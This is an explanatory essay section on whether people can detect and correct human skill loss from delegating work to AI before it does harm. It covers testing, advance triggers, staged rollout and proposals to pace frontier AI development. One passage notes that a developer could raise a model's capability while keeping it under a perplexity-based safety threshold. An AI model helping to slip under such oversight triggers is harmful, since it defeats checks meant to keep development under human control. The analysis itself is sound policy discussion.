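Whether correction can keep up depends on how fast delegation grows compared with how fast people detect and respond to problems. Delegation has grown very fast in some places. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

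AI adoption is much slower in the wider economy. On the same Census question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If that share keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 80 percent in about ten years, or in about seven if it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies.

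| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| AI's share of new code at Anthropic rises from a few percent to over 80 percent | a little over a year |
| Share of American firms using AI rises from 22 to 80 percent at the recent pace | 7 to 10 years |
| Twenty doctors measure a five-point fall in their detection rate | 11 weeks of examinations before AI and 11 after |
| A profession that doesn't track hiring notices a shortage of experts | over 10 years |
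| Congress changes drug law after the thalidomide reports | about a year |
| Britain bans asbestos after experts agree that it causes mesothelioma | over 30 years |

The two measures of delegation aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is self-reported and covers one kind of work at a company whose staff build the tool and know it unusually well. The Census figure counts a firm that uses AI for a single task the same as one that uses it for nearly everything, so the amount each firm delegates could grow rapidly even while the number of firms using AI grows slowly.

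Still, the comparison suggests that in a firm like Anthropic, delegation can go from minor to dominant before anyone finishes a careful study of its effects. Such a firm can also change its practices in weeks, if it knows what to look for and the change doesn't put it at a disadvantage to competitors. Across the economy, there is probably time to measure the loss of particular skills and respond, provided that testing starts soon and governments act as fast as they did in passing the thalidomide law, since the pace of the asbestos ban would be too slow. The supply of experts is the hardest problem to correct, because a profession could take ten years to notice a shortage and another ten to train replacements.

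### The case that correction will work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that there will be time to correct over-delegation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that useful technologies spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, which usually takes decades. Factories, for example, took about forty years to make good use of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and their work. On this view, Anthropic is an exception and the Census figure is more typical.

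The Census figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Slow diffusion also lets late adopters serve as a comparison group for early ones. But time helps only if people use it. British officials had decades of warnings about asbestos and did very little for most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI systems, which is hard to do without the skills that delegation may erode. Regular surveys could settle much of the disagreement about speed if they measured what share of firms' work AI does and how much of it a person checks, not just whether firms use AI.

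People may also notice what is happening and resist, as they already have in some areas. New York, for example, has restricted AI in schools. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure on one institution spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and organisations that refuse to delegate lose out to those that do.

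This reply is weaker where a rule applies to every competitor. Regulators require all airlines to test their pilots' flying regularly, for example, so no airline gains an advantage by skipping the tests. The reply is stronger for competition between countries, which have no common regulator.

Resistance is also a weak corrective when the harm is a loss of skill, because nobody has an obvious grievance. The English textile workers who broke power looms knew what they were losing, whereas the keen trainee gets better results for less effort, and her employer and clients are satisfied. People seem more likely to resist AI for taking their jobs than for making those jobs easier. If workers began to ask for practice without AI before a scandal forced a response, that would be good evidence for the optimists.

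AI might also speed up detection. It could write thousands of equivalent tests, mark them cheaply and search hospital or payroll records for early signs of trouble. More tests would reduce the noise in the data, which causes much of the delay in detecting a faint trend. AI can't shorten the wait for something that hasn't happened yet, such as a shortage of experts that results from not training them ten years earlier. It also can't recover a baseline that nobody measured. Even so, AI testing could be a large improvement in professions that never test anyone after they qualify.

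The apparent circularity of using AI to reveal that people rely too much on AI isn't necessarily a serious problem, because a human examiner can re-mark a sample of the tests and see whether the results agree. This works as long as some examiners can still mark the tests themselves. Having to switch the system off for the test is a greater obstacle, because it reduces output and may annoy the staff.

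Finally, lost skill may not matter if the AI stays reliable. The example of the bookkeeper who fell out of practice gives a rough estimate of how reliable it would have to be. When the system is on, the AI finds 95 of every 100 errors. Of the remaining five, the bookkeeper misses an average of 2.5 if she is out of practice and 1 if she is in practice. When the system is off, she misses 50 of the 100 if she is out of practice and 20 if she is in practice. Suppose that working alone one day in ten is enough to keep her in practice. If the system never fails, this policy raises the average number of missed errors from 2.5 to 2.9, because she misses more on the days she works alone. The policy reduces missed errors overall once the system is down for more than about 1.3 percent of the time, or roughly three working days a year.

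That threshold is low enough to make practice attractive for many jobs, but a very reliable system could meet it. The firm could also have the AI recheck the accounts she does alone, and then practice would take only her time. The calculation leaves out failures that nobody notices, which probably matter more than days when the system is plainly down. A bookkeeper who has lost her skill is less likely to spot these failures. The calculation also treats each firm separately. If every firm uses the same system, they all lose it on the same day, and none can hire a competent bookkeeper from a competitor.

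Firms could find out how much this matters by recording how often their systems fail, how well staff cope when they do, and how quickly people regain lost skills with practice. Fast recovery of skills would most strongly support the optimistic view that trial and error can correct over-delegation, since it would make late correction much easier. Very few organisations seem likely to collect these records while things are going well.

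Reliable AI would address the worry about lost skill but not the one Kulveit and colleagues raise. An AI system that never erred would replace workers, officials and soldiers more completely than an unreliable one, and governments would need their citizens even less. Researchers could look for early signs of this by checking whether politicians pay less attention to occupations that AI has displaced than to similar occupations that it hasn't. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because displaced workers in a mostly human economy still have working relatives, unions and neighbours to speak for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they propose tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. They also admit that nobody has a good external standard for measuring how well a whole economy or state serves people, so those who expect correction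 to work and those who don't could look at the same figures for years without agreeing.

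## Acting before the harm is visible

People can act on a harm before they agree that it has happened. *Feedforward* means acting on a forecast or an early sign, whereas error-driven correction starts only once the result differs from the aim. Suppose the bather in the shower hears somebody turn on the hot tap in the kitchen, which will make his water colder. If he turns up his own hot water at once, the extra heat reaches the shower head at about the same time as the cold, and he may never feel the disturbance.

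If the kitchen tap would cool his shower by 10 degrees and he offsets 8 in advance, he has only 2 degrees left to correct by feel. Because a feedforward action doesn't depend on its own results, it can't produce growing swings by itself, but it also can't correct its own mistakes. If the sound came from next door, he has made his shower 8 degrees too hot and has to correct it by feel. (The Smith predictor also uses a forecast, but it still starts from a measured error.) Most practical precautions therefore improve one part of the correcting loop rather than replace it.

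### Noticing the harm sooner

A *leading indicator* is a measure that changes before the harm does. For a profession's supply of experts, one leading indicator is the hiring of beginners. For a single worker who uses AI, the share of her work that she delegates may not reliably show whether she will lose her skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the keen trainee and the cautious one both delegated more at first, but only the keen one went on to lose her skill.

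An employer who watched only delegation would have worried about both of them. This indicator is therefore mainly useful for deciding whom to test.

Regular testing without AI need not take up much working time. Suppose an insurance office has 50 assessors who normally settle claims with AI. Every quarter, a computer picks ten ordinary claims at random for each assessor and switches off the AI for those claims, and a senior colleague checks the results. Detecting a fall in the assessors' accuracy from 80 to 75 percent takes about 1,100 test claims before the fall and 1,100 after, and each set takes about seven months to collect. If each assessor handles 2,000 claims a year, the tests make up 2 percent of them.

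Random selection matters because assessors might otherwise keep the easy claims for themselves. Someone also has to check that the AI is off, since many of Shen and Tamkin's participants used it after being told not to. The best evidence that such tests reveal something useful comes from the 16 airline pilots who had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display. That weakness would rarely show on an ordinary flight, when the display works.

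### Deciding the response in advance

An *advance trigger* is a measurement that people have agreed in advance will set off a particular response. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households in Bangladesh because a flood forecast had passed the agreed level. The money arrived before the water peaked. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) found that these households were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the exact figure is uncertain.

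Agreeing in advance on a trigger and a response may suit slow harms even better than floods, which develop over days rather than decades, because people often take longer to decide whether to act than to act. The insurance office could agree now that if the unassisted score falls by five points, everyone will work one day in ten without AI until it recovers.

Researchers and companies have also proposed triggers for AI development. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work, and that other developers should be told of the failure and pause as well. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*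 (2026). OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Both schemes are still proposals, so there is no record yet of whether companies would obey a trigger when doing so became expensive.

### Slowing the inflow

*Staged adoption* means introducing something to a few groups first and to the rest only after seeing how the first groups fare. Mexico's government did this in the late 1990s with Progresa, which paid poor families to keep their children in school. It started in 320 randomly chosen villages and added another 186 about 18 months later, so researchers could compare the two groups and show that the payments raised enrolment. That delay would be too short to reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear.

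Staging also slows the growth of a harm, which gives any correction more time. Proportional correction can't control a self-reinforcing harm if the delay exceeds about 1.44 doubling times. If slower adoption made a harm double every ten years instead of every five, the delay limit would rise from about 7 years to about 14.

AI companies sometimes release new models in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. Restricting access this way controls who can misuse a model, but it doesn't create a comparison group for studying lost skill.

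In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They turned to the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes.

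In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would seek a global arrangement. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

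In November he went further and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. He also wanted capability thresholds but gave no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

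Many opponents object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel, and the investor David Sacks said companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. The conflict of interest is real, but it is a better argument against rules companies write for themselves than against legislation, which Amodei also wants. Sacks's suggestion would require every serious competitor to agree.

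Governments have objected for other reasons. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to win the race, while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American companies closely and learn from them. Slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to learn from, so a slowdown might shrink the American lead less than many people expect. That conclusion depends on rough estimates of how much Chinese companies learn this way.

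These proposals were mostly meant to address loss of control and cyberattacks, and they would do little directly about lost skill. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests on a model, but measuring a five-point fall in the performance of twenty doctors takes 11 weeks of examinations after AI arrives. Customers could also keep delegating more work to existing models during any wait. Slower progress might still help beginners, because in Huang and Vishnoi's model a better AI leaves them less room to delegate safely.

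### Better forecasts

A simulator can show people the long-run result of a policy before they choose it. With En-ROADS, a climate simulator that the non-profit Climate Interactive developed with MIT, anyone can move sliders for a carbon price or a subsidy and see the projected temperature almost at once. A user who subsidises clean power finds that emissions fall slowly, partly because existing coal plants keep running.

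Some of the best evidence on what users learn comes from C-ROADS, a related simulator. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 people before and after mock climate negotiations that used the simulator. Participants knew more about the climate afterwards, felt more urgency and were more willing to act. Gains in willingness were associated with gains in urgency but not with gains in knowledge, which fits other evidence that understanding accumulation does little by itself to change people's views on policy. The study had no control group, and it measured intentions rather than what people later did.

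A simulator for lost skill would be much less reliable at present, because nobody has tracked a profession's unassisted skill through ten years of AI use. Physicists, by contrast, can measure how carbon dioxide builds up. A skill simulator could still help an employer see which unknown quantity matters most and then measure it.

### Keeping people in practice

Required practice protects people's ability to respond to whatever goes wrong. Since 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The effect is hard to measure because every airline must comply, which leaves no comparison group. In 2016, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the regulator lacked a good way to assess pilots' manual flying. The practice may also miss part of the problem,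 since the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with thinking tasks than with handling the controls.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, suggests that work-assigning software in offices should occasionally give people tasks that an AI system would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills. For junior staff, it would track progress and choose tasks at the edge of their ability, with less AI help as they improve. The paper also proposes that the software require more thought from people who check AI output when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. It shouldn't require this constantly, because people would start approving everything.

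The plan is sensible but untested, and it would slow work down. A firm under pressure could drop the practice without anyone noticing for years.

Huang and Vishnoi tried three interventions in their model. In the first, the learner cuts her delegation twice as fast whenever her work is better than the AI's. This helps experts, but the equations imply that it does nothing for a beginner who is worse than the AI, because the rule never applies to her.

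The second is a perceived penalty for delegating, such as a training programme that rewards practice. If λ is the penalty, the learner behaves as if the AI's error were (1 − θa)² + λ. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has an error of 0.04. A penalty of 0.21 makes the learner treat this as 0.25, the error of an AI with a skill of 0.5. A beginner with a skill of 0.4 can then delegate up to 24 percent and still reach full skill, up from 1.7 percent. But her work is worse for a while. If she delegates 20 percent, her average error starts at about 0.30, compared with 0.04 if she delegated everything.

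The third is a penalty when a teacher detects AI output, which raises the error that counts against the learner from (1 − θa)² to 1 − θa. Even if the teacher caught every case, an AI with a skill of 0.8 would be as attractive as an unpenalised one with a skill of 0.55. For an AI with a skill of 0.95, the equivalent is 0.78, so the penalty weakens as AI improves. A direct reward for practice looks more promising, though nobody has tested any of the three on real learners in this form.

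### The case against anticipation

Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist who defended trial and error, thought societies put too much faith in prevention. He contrasted *anticipation*, preventing predicted dangers, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and to recover. Spending on the wrong danger leaves less money for the dangers that do occur.

Suppose a town faces 20 equally likely and equally damaging dangers, exactly one of which will occur. It can afford to prevent five of them, which gives it a 25 percent chance of avoiding the damage. Spending the same money on savings and repair crews would halve the damage whichever danger occurs. Prevention becomes the better choice only if somebody can narrow the list to fewer than ten.

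Wildavsky also argued that strict prevention stops people from trying things that would have made them safer, as the drug lag did. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. His argument is strong for unknown dangers, but it assumes that people can recover afterwards, and repair crews can't undo a worker's exposure to asbestos.

Even a fairly good warning system produces many false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 occupations a government screens have a serious loss of skill. If the test detects 80 percent of real losses and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other occupations, it will find 16 real losses and raise 98 false alarms.

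| | Serious loss | No serious loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Eighty-six percent of the alarms are false. Under the earlier condition for acting or waiting, an expensive response to a single alarm is justified only if ignoring a true alarm would do more than six times as much damage as responding to a false one would waste.

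A second test of the 114 occupations, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would leave about 13 real alarms and 10 false ones. Action would then be worthwhile if the damage from waiting were at least about 80 percent of the wasted cost. But the two tests together miss about seven of the 20 real losses. The second test also takes time, and it is less useful if it shares the first one's flaws, such as badly chosen tasks. The first alarm should therefore usually lead to something cheap and quick, such as another test.

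Indicators can also lose their meaning once people treat them as targets, which is known as *Goodhart's law* after the economist Charles Goodhart. Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that emphasized test results. Scores fell when the district changed its test, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test again, pupils scored about half a school year lower in mathematics than earlier pupils, whose teachers had been preparing them for it. If an employer paid bonuses for unassisted scores, staff would probably rehearse for the test. Testing staff on randomly chosen real work, without rewarding or punishing individuals for the results, would reduce this problem.

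A trigger based on perplexity could have the same weakness. A company might use better tools or further training to make a model more capable without improving its prediction of text, so the model would stay below the threshold.

An indicator can improve while the harm gets worse, even if nobody is gaming it. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. In a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but raised the risk of death, so anyone who responds to a leading indicator should keep measuring the harm itself.

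### When anticipation and resilience work together

Anticipation and resilience compete when they draw on the same budget, and when prevention gives people fewer chances to learn to cope. A firm that buys a second AI system as a backup will have fewer outages, but its staff will almost never work without AI. If both systems fail or make the same mistake, the staff will be less able to take over than if they had dealt with a few outages.

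Anticipation and resilience complement each other when the precaution protects the ability to recover. Practicing work without AI is a form of anticipation because people have to start before their skills fade, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which system will fail or when. Wildavsky's argument supports this kind of precaution, since resilience to an AI failure depends on people who can still do the work. Spare stock in a supply chain also helps with recovery, but skills, unlike stored goods, fade without use.

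Early action also helps resilience when it leaves a smaller error to correct, as with the bather who allowed for most of the cold water and adjusted the rest by feel. If people can't reverse a harm, no later adjustment makes up for a missed warning, so they should accept more false alarms. If they can recover quickly, it makes more sense to spend the money on spotting and repairing the harm.
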